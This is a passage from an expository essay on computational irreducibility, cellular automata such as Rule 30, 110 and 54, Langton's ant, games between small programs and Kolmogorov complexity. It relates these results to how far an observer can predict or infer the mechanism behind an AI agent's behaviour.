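No procedure can tell, for every starting row of Rule 110, whether the pattern that marks a halt will appear. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this kind of result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

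Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the word "delete". To find out whether another program M halts, they could write a new program that runs M silently and prints "delete" if M finishes. Running the checker on the new program would show whether M halts. No method can do that for every M, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem rules out only a procedure that always answers and is never wrong, for programs with unlimited memory and time. A checker can be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest, so an observer may still be able to predict some of what an AI agent will do. Real agents are also finite. Like Rule 30 on a ring of n cells, a deterministic machine with n bits of memory and no new input must start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, unless it halts first. An observer can settle the question by running the machine until it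 halts or repeats.

For real agents, the obstacle to prediction is the amount of computation required, which depends on how much detail the observer wants. Even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. If an operator stops an agent after 200 actions, one run from a fixed starting state is enough to find out what it does from there. Finding out what it does for every possible request would take far more runs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different requests of a thousand tokens, and the replies from websites and other tools multiply the cases further.

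### Giving up detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld examined how much an observer gains by giving up detail. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) reports their attempt to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata, that is, to replace blocks of cells with single cells that follow a rule of their own. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells.
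2. Choose a projection, which assigns one value to each possible block.
3. Take every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and project the middle block that results.
4. Check whether the answer depends only on the three projected values at the start. If it does, those answers form the table of a coarse rule. If not, try another projection or block size.

Written as a formula, with F for N steps of the original rule, P for the projection and g for the coarse rule, the condition is

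P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. An observer who wants only the coarse picture can then project the starting row once and run g from there. The result is exact.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 001, 100 or 111, and from a random start the row looks like noise. But three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. If the blocks have three cells and the projection records only whether all three are 1, then a block is all 1s exactly when it and both its neighbours were all 1s three steps earlier. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, a class 1 rule under which solid regions of 1s shrink steadily from their edges.

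The projection discards details that make a large difference to the original automaton. A small change to Rule 146's starting row can cause differences that spread without limit, but if both versions of the row have the same projection, their coarse histories are identical.

| Original automaton | Cells per block | What the coarse cell records | What the coarse rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | 3 | Whether all the cells are 1 | Solid regions shrink (Rule 128) |
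| Rule 105 | 2 | Whether the two cells match | XORs three neighbouring cells (Rule 150) |
| Rule 184 | 2 | How many cells are 1 | Follows empty road, flowing traffic and jams |
| Rule 110 | 5 | Whether the block is 01010 | Turns everything to 0 (Rule 0) |
| Albert and Culik's universal automaton | 2 | Three kinds of lasting structure | Leaves every cell as it is |

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Twelve are in class 3 and four in class 2. The search covered only small blocks because the number of projections grows very quickly with block size. With four cells per block, there are already 65,534 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each possible block, excluding the two that give every block the same value. They didn't know whether the 16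 are impossible to coarse-grain in principle or whether a bigger search would find a way.

The figure of 240 overstates how much simpler the rules become. Rule 105 turns into a rule of about the same complexity. For Rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of twelve cells and eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks by merging, but the resulting automaton still has nearly 3,000 values per cell. Rule 110 can also be reduced to Rule 0, because it never produces the block 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. An observer who tracks only that block can make perfect predictions about Rule 110, which is a universal computer, but learns nothing from them. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this case trivial.

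Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-state universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its coarse version has four states and never changes, so it correctly predicts where certain structures will persist but leaves out the complicated activity around them. However, Albert and Culik had left part of their rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, which made an unchanging coarse version easier to find.

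A system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable in summary, though there are few clear examples. Rule 146 has an informative summary, but nobody has proved that its detail is irreducible. Rule 110 is provably undecidable, but its simple summary is uninformative. Every attempt to find an exact summary of Rule 30 has failed, though rougher forecasts are easy. For example, about half of the next million cells in its centre column will probably be 1s.

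The success rate is still far above chance. With two cells per block, about a third of the elementary rules have a valid two-valued projection, compared with about one in 16 million random four-state automata of the same size. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the difference arises because the coarse table's entries all follow from the elementary rule's eight-entry table, which makes them highly regular. They conjecture that nearly all automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale.

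Summaries drawn from watching a system are less reliable than ones derived from its rule. Gray describes an automaton called bootstrap percolation, in which a dead cell comes alive if at least two of its four neighbours are alive, and live cells never die. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with 3 per cent alive at the start, separate islands form and growth usually stops within about 60 steps. With 5 per cent, life usually fills the grid. The threshold between these outcomes falls towards zero as the grid gets larger, so a 3 per cent start also fills a big enough grid. Some experimenters had wrongly concluded that there was a critical density between 3 and 5 per cent. A few averages used to sum up a group of language-model agents may likewise mislead when the group grows.

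### What language models learned from three rules

Researchers can train a neural network on a rule's output and see what it learns. Unlike Israeli and Goldenfeld's search through projections, this lets them vary how much computing power the observer has.

Comparing observers requires a measure of structure that takes their computing power into account. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, ignores how long that program takes to run. The first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column have very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print them all if it runs long enough. But the cells look random to an observer who doesn't have time to run it.

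Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure for observers with limited time. Suppose a sender wants to transmit some data X in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data, then uses those probabilities to encode the actual data. Likely data need few bits, and surprising data need many. This is a two-part code, and its average length is

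|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is an average over the data. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. For the program that makes the total shortest, the first part is the epiplexity of the data and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is what this observer can usefully learn, and the entropy is what remains unpredictable to it.

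For a million fair coin tosses, the best program gives every sequence the same probability. The program is short, and encoding the tosses with it takes a million bits, so the entropy is high and the epiplexity is close to zero. Both are small for a string that alternates 0 and 1. For English text, a longer program that captures spelling and grammar saves more bits than it adds, because it makes the words easier to predict. The output of a good pseudorandom generator counts as almost pure entropy, even though a short program produced it.

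Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues searched among neural networks. They measured how much a network had learned by how many bits it takes to reproduce its training. Counting its weights would overstate the amount, because most of a large network may be doing little. In their more rigorous method, a student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network, and each step takes a number of bits roughly equal to the difference between their predictions. A quicker method uses the area between the falling curve of training errors and its final level. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute and could guide a network during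 training.

The main experiment used small language models trained on pairs of rows, each 64 cells long. The second row was the result of applying a fixed rule to the first 48 times. The first row came from running the same rule for 1,000 steps on a random row, to get past any unusual opening behaviour. The models received the rows but not the rule. The estimates of structure and entropy are for a test set of 100 million tokens.

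| Rule | Class | Errors during training | Remaining unpredictability | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | Fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | 3 | Did not fall | Maximal | None |
| 54 | 4 | Kept falling slowly with more computing power | Medium | High |

Rule 15 makes each cell the opposite of its left neighbour. Every step therefore moves the row one cell to the right and swaps 0s with 1s. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so a model only has to copy each cell from 48 places to its left.

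Language models can learn Rule 30 over short runs. In another experiment, models trained to predict only eight steps learned to do it perfectly, though they had more trouble recovering the earlier row from the later one. The obstacle in the main experiment therefore seems to be the length of the run. A program that applied the rule 48 times would be short and always right, but the models didn't have the computing power to run it, and they found no partial regularities to use instead.

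Under Rule 54, a 0 becomes 1 if either neighbour is 1, and a 1 survives only if both neighbours are 0. Its table is no longer than Rule 30's, but the rule produces patterns that a model can learn piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues had reported something similar in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024). They trained language models on the output of elementary automata, tested them on other tasks, and found that class 4 rules made the most useful training data. Finzi and colleagues offer the high epiplexity they found for Rule 54 as an explanation for this result.

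These amounts depend on the observer's knowledge as well as its speed. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. A learner that has Rule 15's table has almost nothing left to discover, and one that has Rule 30's table needs only the time to compute the result.

### More structure than the rule contains

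Finzi and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a simple rule's output can learn more than the rule, using a run of 64 steps of Rule 54. Some models had to predict the last row directly. Others had to write out every fourth row on the way, so each stage required only four steps of the rule.

With little computing power, the direct models gave the shorter two-part code. As computing power increased, they learned more structure, well beyond what is needed to describe an eight-entry table. At a certain level of computing power, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly became better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out only two, four or eight rows in total gave no advantage.

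The researchers suggest that the models with enough computing power learned to apply the rule repeatedly, which is slow but needs only a short program. Those with less power had to learn which patterns travel across the row, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. That takes a longer program but far less computation. The drop in code length fits this explanation well, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not look inside the networks for representations of these patterns.

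In another experiment, models had to predict the result of running Rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. Producing the data only requires running the rule and deleting some cells. Predicting the final row is harder, because the model has to work out which hidden values are consistent with the part of the final row it has seen so far. The models eventually predicted as well as possible. The computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination, and the epiplexity also increased.

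Chess has the same imbalance. Its rules fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, if it had an impossible amount of time. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned only from the rules and from playing against itself, yet its network has tens of millions of weights. Much of what a network stores may therefore replace computation that would take too long.

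If the best available account of an AI agent's behaviour is long and full of special cases, the agent may really work that way, or the observer may lack the computing power to run a shorter account. Finzi and colleagues caution that their Rule 54 result is unusual because more computing power normally reveals more structure in natural data, so observers can't count on the same sudden simplification.

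### Are the patterns really there?

If a faster observer can do without the travelling patterns, they may belong only to the slower observer's method of prediction and not to the automaton itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered this possibility in "Real Patterns" (1991), using the Game of Life. In this automaton, each square of a grid has eight neighbours. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of them are alive, and a live one survives if two or three are. A glider is a group of five live squares that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

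Dennett counts a pattern in an image as real if some description using it is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. One of his examples is a row of black and white squares, like a bar code, printed with varying amounts of noise. If a tenth of the dots are wrong, describing the bar code and listing the errors takes less space than listing every dot, but if half are wrong, using the bar code no longer shortens the description. This method of description is close to a two-part code, which gives the pattern first and then the exceptions.

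Gliders easily pass Dennett's test, even for an observer fast enough to compute every cell. Epiplexity differs because it counts only the shortest code available to a given observer. When a faster observer finds a shorter code, epiplexity no longer counts the glider description, but that description remains true and still takes less space than listing the cells. The drop in the Rule 54 experiment therefore doesn't show that the slower models had learned something false.

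Israeli and Goldenfeld found several valid coarse descriptions of the same automaton, so observers have some choice. Rule 146, for example, reduces to Rule 128 and also to a much more detailed automaton with 62 values per cell. Like the physicists Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore, they conclude that coarse descriptions are partly objective and partly chosen, because the automaton's rule determines which projections work and the observer picks among them according to interest. A valid description isn't necessarily useful, as Rule 110's reduction to Rule 0 shows.

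Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs and desires. Since Life can carry out any computation, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other patterns. A viewer who treated the configuration as a chess player trying to win could predict its next move in seconds, though the prediction might be wrong. Computing every cell would give the right answer but take an immense amount of work. Dennett held that talk of beliefs and goals describes real patterns of this kind. He also thought that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same system, make different mistakes and predict it equally well overall, with no deeper fact to show which of them was right.

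The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter view, on which beliefs are particular structures inside the mind that cause behaviour. The two views differ on whether an AI agent that reliably behaves as if it wants to pass its tests really wants to. On Dennett's view, it does if that description predicts its actions well enough and briefly enough. Fodor's view also requires something inside the agent that represents the goal, which successful prediction doesn't establish. Gliders show that prediction can succeed without such a representation. No cell stores a glider's direction, and the rule contains nothing about diagonals, yet anyone can correctly predict where the glider will be in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way.

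## Simulated agents that follow a few lines of rules

The simplest simulated agents have a position, and they read what is under them, change it and move on. Some have rules even shorter than Rule 30's table. In an elementary cellular automaton, by contrast, nothing moves or acts, because every cell stays where it is and all the cells update at once.

The computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced the best-known example in 1986. Langton's ant occupies one cell of an endless grid of white and black cells and faces north, east, south or west. Its rule has two lines:

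1. On a white cell, turn right, paint the cell black and move forward one cell.
2. On a black cell, turn left, paint the cell white and move forward one cell.

The ant is an agent in the sense used for AI products, because its actions change what it observes later. Suppose it starts at (0, 0), facing north, on an all-white grid.

| Step | Cell | Colour found | Turn | New heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
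| 1 | (0, 0) | White | Right | East |
| 2 | (1, 0) | White | Right | South |
| 3 | (1, −1) | White | Right | West |
| 4 | (0, −1) | White | Right | North |
| 5 | (0, 0) | Black | Left | West |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | White | Right | North |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | White | Right | East |
| 8 | (0, 1) | White | Right | South |
| 9 | (0, 0) | White | Right | West |
| 10 | (−1, 0) | Black | Left | South |

After eight steps the ant is back at its starting cell, in the middle of a pattern that looks the same upside down (# is black):

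```
# # .
# . #
. # #
```

The symmetry breaks and returns several times. Gale, Propp and colleagues (1995), in *Further Travels with My Ant*, show the symmetry at steps 184, 368 and 472 and call it unexplained. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, describes the path as erratic from about step 500 until around step 10,000, when the ant begins a routine of 104 steps that leaves it two cells further along a diagonal. The ant repeats this routine forever. The trail looks like a road, so researchers call it the highway.

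Once a highway has begun on an otherwise white grid, it never stops. After 104 steps the pattern around the ant is the same, only shifted, and the cells ahead are still white, so the ant must repeat the same moves over the next 104 steps. It is much harder to explain why the ant always seems to end up building a highway.

### What mathematicians have proved about the ant

Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved in 1992 that the ant's path is unbounded, whatever the starting pattern. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024), in *Ants on the highway*, give a short version of the argument:

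1. The ant makes a quarter-turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. If we divide the grid into two sets of cells like a chessboard, the ant always enters the cells of one set horizontally and leaves them vertically. In the other set it does the reverse.
2. Suppose the path stayed inside a finite area. As with Rule 30 on a ring, some combination of colours, position and heading would eventually recur. Because the rule also determines each previous step, the whole history would be one repeating cycle, and the ant would return endlessly to every cell it had ever visited.
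3. Take the rightmost column that the ant visits, and the highest visited cell in that column. The ant never visits the cell above it or the cell to its right. If the ant enters this corner cell horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn.
4. The cell changes colour at every visit, so on the next visit the ant turns left and moves up, out of the area. This contradicts the assumption. If the ant enters the corner cell vertically, the same argument works with left and right turns exchanged.

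Etse has since put a limit on how long the escape can take. While the ant is inside an area, no colouring of that area can occur twice, so the ant must leave an area of d cells within 2ᵈ steps. The real limit is often far lower. For a strip two cells high and ten long, 2ᵈ is more than a million, but Etse proves that the ant leaves within 54 steps.

An unbounded path could still wander irregularly forever. The highway conjecture is that the ant always ends up on the highway if the starting pattern has finitely many black cells. According to Etse, nobody had proved this as of June 2026. The evidence comes from simulation. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao ran the ant at least 100 million times, each time from a random pattern of 11 by 11 cells, and it reached the 104-step highway every time. But there are about 2.7 × 10³⁶ such patterns, so the runs covered only a tiny fraction of them.

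The same researchers are cautious because of their simulations of generalised ants, whose cells go through a longer cycle of colours, with a left or right turn assigned to each colour. The ant with the turns left, left, right, left reached a highway within 100,000 steps in about 23 per cent of runs. The highway had a period of 384 steps in all but about three in a million of those cases, which had other periods. A smaller survey would have found only the 384-step highway. The original ant may have equally rare exceptions that nobody has seen.

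Some other generalised ants do not always build highways. Gale and colleagues proved that, from a blank grid, the ant with the turns left, left, right, right keeps returning to its starting cell and building larger mirror-symmetric figures, so it never reaches a highway. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) presents two ants that build highways from some finite patterns but behave quite differently when started from others. A proof of the original conjecture will therefore have to use something specific to Langton's rule.

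The ant can also compute. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* (Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, 2002) describes patterns of cells that act as logic gates, with the ant's path carrying the signal. The NOT gate starts with its output set to false. If the input is false, the ant's path crosses the output cells and flips them to true. If the input is true, the path goes straight to the exit. The ant works through rows of such gates from top to bottom. A final pattern then sends it along a highway so that it can't return and change the output.

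A finite pattern of gates can evaluate any one logical circuit, but a computation of unlimited length needs a grid with infinitely many copies of a circuit, one row for each step. The ant is therefore universal only in the weak sense that applies to Rule 110 in Cook's proof, and here too someone has to write the program into the starting pattern. If the highway conjecture is true, the ant cannot be universal with finite starting patterns. Any question about such a pattern could be answered by running the ant until the highway appeared, whereas no procedure can answer every question about a universal system.

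### When the complexity is in the surroundings

When Langton's ant starts on a white grid, the only irregularities it meets are ones it has made. In 1969 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, considered an ant crossing a beach, where the irregularities are already there. The ant's path is full of turns and detours and would be hard to describe. Simon pointed out that a small machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, might take much the same path. He hypothesised that the ant is simple and that its path is complex mostly because the beach is complex.

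This claim is only about the ant's route, since keeping six legs moving over loose sand may take complex machinery. It can be tested by putting the same ant on a smooth floor. If the ant walks nearly straight there, the turns came from the beach. Langton's ant would fail this test because its path is irregular even on a blank grid.

The same question applies to the log of an AI agent repairing a program. Two hundred different commands may reflect an elaborate plan, or they may be fairly routine responses to two hundred different error messages. Simon extended the hypothesis to human beings, but only by counting much of what people hold in memory as part of their environment. By the same reasoning, much of what a language model has stored in its weights would count as environment, and the remaining "agent" would be simple almost by definition. We can therefore learn little about an AI agent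 from the hypothesis until someone specifies what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a related point in his 1984 book *Vehicles* by designing machines on paper. One of them has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor runs. How the machine moves in response to light depends on which sensor connects to which motor.

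Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 2. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades and comes to rest somewhere dark. If each sensor instead drives the motor on the opposite side, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. Both readings rise as it gets closer, so it speeds up and crashes into the lamp. Braitenberg observed that a spectator would describe the first vehicle as afraid of the light and the second as aggressive, although the two differ only in their wiring.

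Braitenberg's law of uphill analysis and downhill invention holds that it is fairly easy to build a small machine and watch what it does, but much harder to work out the inside of an unfamiliar machine from its behaviour. He added that people who analyse a machine from outside tend to overestimate how complicated it is. Machlin and Stout (1990), in *Complex behavior of simple machines*, make the same point about small Turing machines. These behave in far more complicated ways than most people would guess, so people tend to overestimate how many states a machine has.

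Their work also qualifies the "downhill" half of the law. They found some of their machines by exhaustive search, and remark that such machines would be exceedingly difficult to design. Invention is easy if any behaviour will do, but building a tiny machine that does one particular surprising thing can be very hard.

### How rare complex behaviour is

Rule 30, Langton's ant and Braitenberg's vehicles are hand-picked examples. Finding out how typical they are requires listing every rule of a given kind and counting how many produce complex behaviour. Wolfram did this for several kinds of rule in *A New Kind of Science*, usually starting from a blank or nearly blank row.

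Mobile automata resemble a one-dimensional version of Langton's ant. In a row of cells, one is active at a time. Depending on the colours of that cell and its two neighbours, the rule recolours the active cell and then makes the cell to its left or right the active one. There are eight possible neighbourhoods and four possible outcomes for each, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 rules. Wolfram found that none of them produces anything more complex than repetition and simple nesting.

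If the rule can also recolour the two neighbours, there are 16⁸ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. In random samples from this larger family, more than 99 per cent of the rules produced repetitive behaviour, and one in every few thousand produced a nested pattern. Wolfram searched about 50,000 rules before finding a pattern that looked random, but its active cell still moved regularly. He had to search a few million to find one in which the movement also looked random.

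| Family | Number of rules | Rules whose behaviour looks random |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary cellular automata | 256 | 10 |
| Cellular automata that count the black cells among five | 64 | 13 |
| Mobile automata, simple | 65,536 | None |
| Mobile automata, extended | About 4.3 billion | One found after about 50,000 |
| Turing machines, 2 states and 2 colours | 4,096 | None |
| Turing machines, 3 states and 2 colours | About 3 million | None |
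| Turing machines, 4 states and 2 colours | About 4.3 billion | About 5 in a million |

The proportion of simple rules that produce complex behaviour ranges from zero to a fifth, so no single figure describes how common it is. Wolfram concedes that complex behaviour is "particularly widespread" in cellular automata and that he was fortunate to have studied them first. Even when complex behaviour is rare, the number of cases can be large, since five in a million of the four-state Turing machines is more than 20,000 machines.

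Wolfram reads the Turing machine figures as evidence of a threshold. Two or three states are too few for apparent randomness, four are enough, and adding more makes it slightly more common without producing any new kind of behaviour. The figures show that very small rules can produce apparent randomness. The claim that larger rules add nothing new rests on how the patterns look, and two patterns can look equally random even if one machine is sorting a list and the other is doing nothing useful.

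The length of a search makes a large difference to what it finds. Wolfram describes looking at the first hundred mobile automata, then the first thousand, then the first ten thousand, and finding only repetition and nesting. Someone less confident of finding complex behaviour might have stopped there and reported that mobile automata always behave simply. Wolfram instead wrote a program that searched ten million of them, using criteria for complex behaviour.

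These counts give every rule in a list the same weight, but engineers train an AI agent's network until it performs well and discard versions that fail. A behaviour that is rare among all possible rules may therefore be common among the ones they keep. Anyone who uses the frequencies to guess the mechanism behind an output needs to allow for that selection.

### Small programs that play against each other

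Langton's ant is the only thing that changes its surroundings, whereas much of what an AI agent responds to comes from other agents. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram (2026) studied the simplest version of interaction between agents by having small deterministic programs play repeated games against each other.

The main game was matching pennies. In each round both players choose one of two actions. The first player gains 1 if the actions match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second player's payoffs are the reverse. Each program's only input is the list of its opponent's past moves. Wolfram generally took every program of a given size, played it against every program in another set and ranked the programs by average payoff. The study compared three kinds of program:

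- A finite state machine has a few states, each with an action attached. The opponent's latest move determines which state comes next.
- A cellular automaton starts from a row made up of the opponent's moves so far. It runs for as many steps as there have been moves, and the value of one cell gives the next action.
- A Turing machine has the opponent's moves on its tape and runs until its head passes the right-hand end. Some never get there and so never produce a move.

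Wolfram wanted to know whether competition favours complicated programs, complicated behaviour or neither. He measured how complicated a machine's behaviour was by recording its moves against all its opponents and seeing how far a standard compression program could shrink the record. Among the 956 distinct finite state machines with three states, this measure had no strong connection with success, and only some of the top machines behaved simply.

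The size of the machine made a clear difference.

| Finite state machine | Opponents | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best with 2 states | All with 2 states | 0.151 |
| Best with 3 states | All with 2 states | 0.593 |
| One with 10 states, found by mutation | All with 2 states | 1 |
| The same 10-state machine | All with 3 states | 0.603 |

A payoff of 1 means the machine eventually wins every round. Wolfram found the ten-state machine by starting from a random one and making small random changes, keeping each change unless it lowered the payoff. The finished machine settles into different groups of its states against different opponents, so it contains something like a separate routine for each type. It fails against some three-state machines because it has no routine that fits them. Its extra size lets it store more responses, each of which can be simple.

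Wolfram played 19,683 three-colour cellular automaton rules against the 16 two-colour ones. The rules with the highest payoffs tended to produce plain, repetitive patterns, while those with the most complicated behaviour averaged close to zero. He had noticed the same tendency in an earlier contest between the 256 elementary rules. In one comparison of Turing machines, adding a second state did not improve the best average payoff against one-state machines, which stayed at about 0.81.

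Simple players can produce a complicated match. Two of the two-colour cellular automata behave simply on their own, but when they play each other the moves show no sign of repeating, and after 500 rounds it was still unclear which would win. An observer who saw only that match could easily conclude that both players used elaborate strategies. A match between two finite state machines, by contrast, must eventually repeat, with a period no longer than the product of their numbers of states, which is nine rounds for two three-state machines.

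Wolfram repeated the experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The best two-state machine was "grim trigger", which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, ranked much lower. It had won a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, but people had chosen its entries. Wolfram's opponents were all the distinct two-state machines, including many that no person would submit.

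The ranking also depends on the length of the match. Grim trigger took the lead only after 13 rounds, and with three-state machines the final order took more than 500 rounds to emerge. In matching pennies, ranking the three-state machines by median instead of mean payoff produced a different winner. A program can be called best only for a given set of opponents, number of rounds and way of averaging.

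### Learning rules that can do almost anything

Wolfram's programs keep the same rule throughout a match. Replicator dynamics is a standard model of players who learn as they go, and its rule fits on one line. Suppose a player chooses each action i with probability xᵢ. The matrix A lists the payoff of every action against every other. The probabilities then change at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

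where the payoff of action i is (Ax)ᵢ and the average is xᵀAx. Actions that do better than average become more frequent, and the rest become less frequent. Biologists use the same equation for competing species, with xᵢ as each species' share of the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In one example population, half play rock, 30 per cent play paper and 20 per cent play scissors.

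| Action | Share | Payoff against this population | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

Paper spreads because rock is common. Once paper is common, scissors spread, and then rock does. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares stays constant, here at 0.03. At the equilibrium, where each share is a third, the product would be about 0.037, so the population circles the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

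With two separate learners, the motion can become chaotic, as Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 for two players who each adjust their own probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. If ties score zero, the motion is regular. If one player gains a little from a tie and the other loses the same amount, some starting probabilities still lead to regular motion, but others lead to chaos. Four numbers describe the whole state, two for each player, since each player's third probability follows from the other two.

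In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) asked whether, for a given behaviour, there is a game whose learners would produce it. They proved that replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes, given the right payoff matrix.

The proof first approximates the target system by equations in which each quantity's growth rate is a sum of products of powers, such as 2xy or x²z. Replicator dynamics can't express these products directly, because payoffs are weighted sums of the shares. The proof therefore gives each product its own variable. If w stands for xy, then the growth rate of w is the growth rate of x plus that of y, and both are weighted sums of the new variables. The proof then rescales the variables into shares that add up to 1. The resulting game has at least one more action than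 there are distinct products in the equations.

For example, they built a game whose learners trace the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped set of paths that made chaos famous in weather research. The learners also have "no regret", meaning that their average payoff falls behind that of the best single action, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that shrinks to zero over time. Learners can therefore perform well on average while behaving chaotically from moment to moment.

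A year later Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine. They took a system of polynomial equations in 18 variables that other mathematicians had proved universal and converted it into a game by the same method. The Turing machine halts with a given output exactly when the players' probabilities enter a particular region. So no procedure can decide, for every game and starting mixture, whether the learners will ever reach a given region. Whether they converge to an equilibrium can also be undecidable.

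The theorem assumes that time is continuous and probabilities are exact. Software learns in separate steps, usually by the multiplicative weights method, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff and then rescales. Each step introduces a small error, and the only available bound on the total error grows exponentially. Andrade and colleagues could show only that, for any fixed number of steps of computation, a small enough step size works. They left open whether the stepwise method is universal.

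The behaviour in these theorems comes partly from the game and its starting point, not from the one-line learning rule alone. In the 2021 result, the payoff matrix encodes the target system. In the 2022 result, the matrix supplies a universal computer, and the players' starting probabilities hold the program and its data. The proof requires that a finite computation be able to produce both, so nobody can hide the answer in the starting point. The limits set by Cotler and colleagues do much the same for Rule 110. The matrix for rock-paper-scissors has nine entries, while the universal game may need as many as 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, which would give its matrix more than 10³⁴ entries. The researchers think this bound is far from tight, but nobody has found a small matrix that works. Chaos needs only a three-action game with a small payoff for ties, and Andrade and colleagues cite experiments in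 which it was the usual outcome of learning in games.

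## What outputs can and cannot prove about the mechanism

The results so far go from a known rule to its behaviour. Someone judging an AI agent has to reason in the other direction, from a record of outputs to the mechanism that produced it. Kolmogorov complexity makes part of this problem exact. It is the size of the smallest program that could have produced the record.

### The shortest program behind a record

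Suppose a deterministic rule with no input produces n bits of output. A program can reproduce those bits if it contains four things:

1. An interpreter that can run any rule of this kind, which takes c bits.
2. The rule itself, which takes R bits.
3. The starting state, which takes S bits.
4. The number n, so that the program stops in the right place. This takes about log₂ n bits, plus roughly 2 log₂ log₂ n more to mark where the number ends.

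The Kolmogorov complexity K of the output is therefore at most

R + S + c + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n

Only the last two terms depend on the length of the record, and they grow very slowly. Going from a thousand outputs to a billion adds about 23 bits. For Rule 30's centre column, 69 characters of the programming language Python are enough to print the first billion cells, given plenty of time and memory:

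```
r = 1
for i in range(10**9):
    print(r >> i & 1)
    r ^= r*2 | r*4
```

The number r holds a whole row in binary. At eight bits per character, the program is 552 bits long. The length would be different in another programming language, but Finzi and colleagues note that switching languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount.

Very few strings have such short programs, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵏ can be printed by a program at least k bits shorter than itself. If a billion bits came from coin tosses, the chance that any 552-bit program could print them would be below 1 in 2 to the power of 999 million. Anyone who shows such a program has therefore practically proved that the bits did not come from a coin.

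The same bound applies to an agent if the program also receives the agent's inputs. R then includes the network's weights, which come to about 3.8 trillion bits for Qwen3-235B. The bound is useless for most records because a program can contain the record itself. Writing out 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, so a program slightly larger than that could print any transcript of that length.

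### Chaitin's theorem

If a short program can reproduce the record, a small mechanism could have produced it. The real mechanism may still be large, since large machines can also print simple strings. Proving that no short program exists would be more informative, because the real mechanism would then have to be large. But in the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than a certain fixed length.

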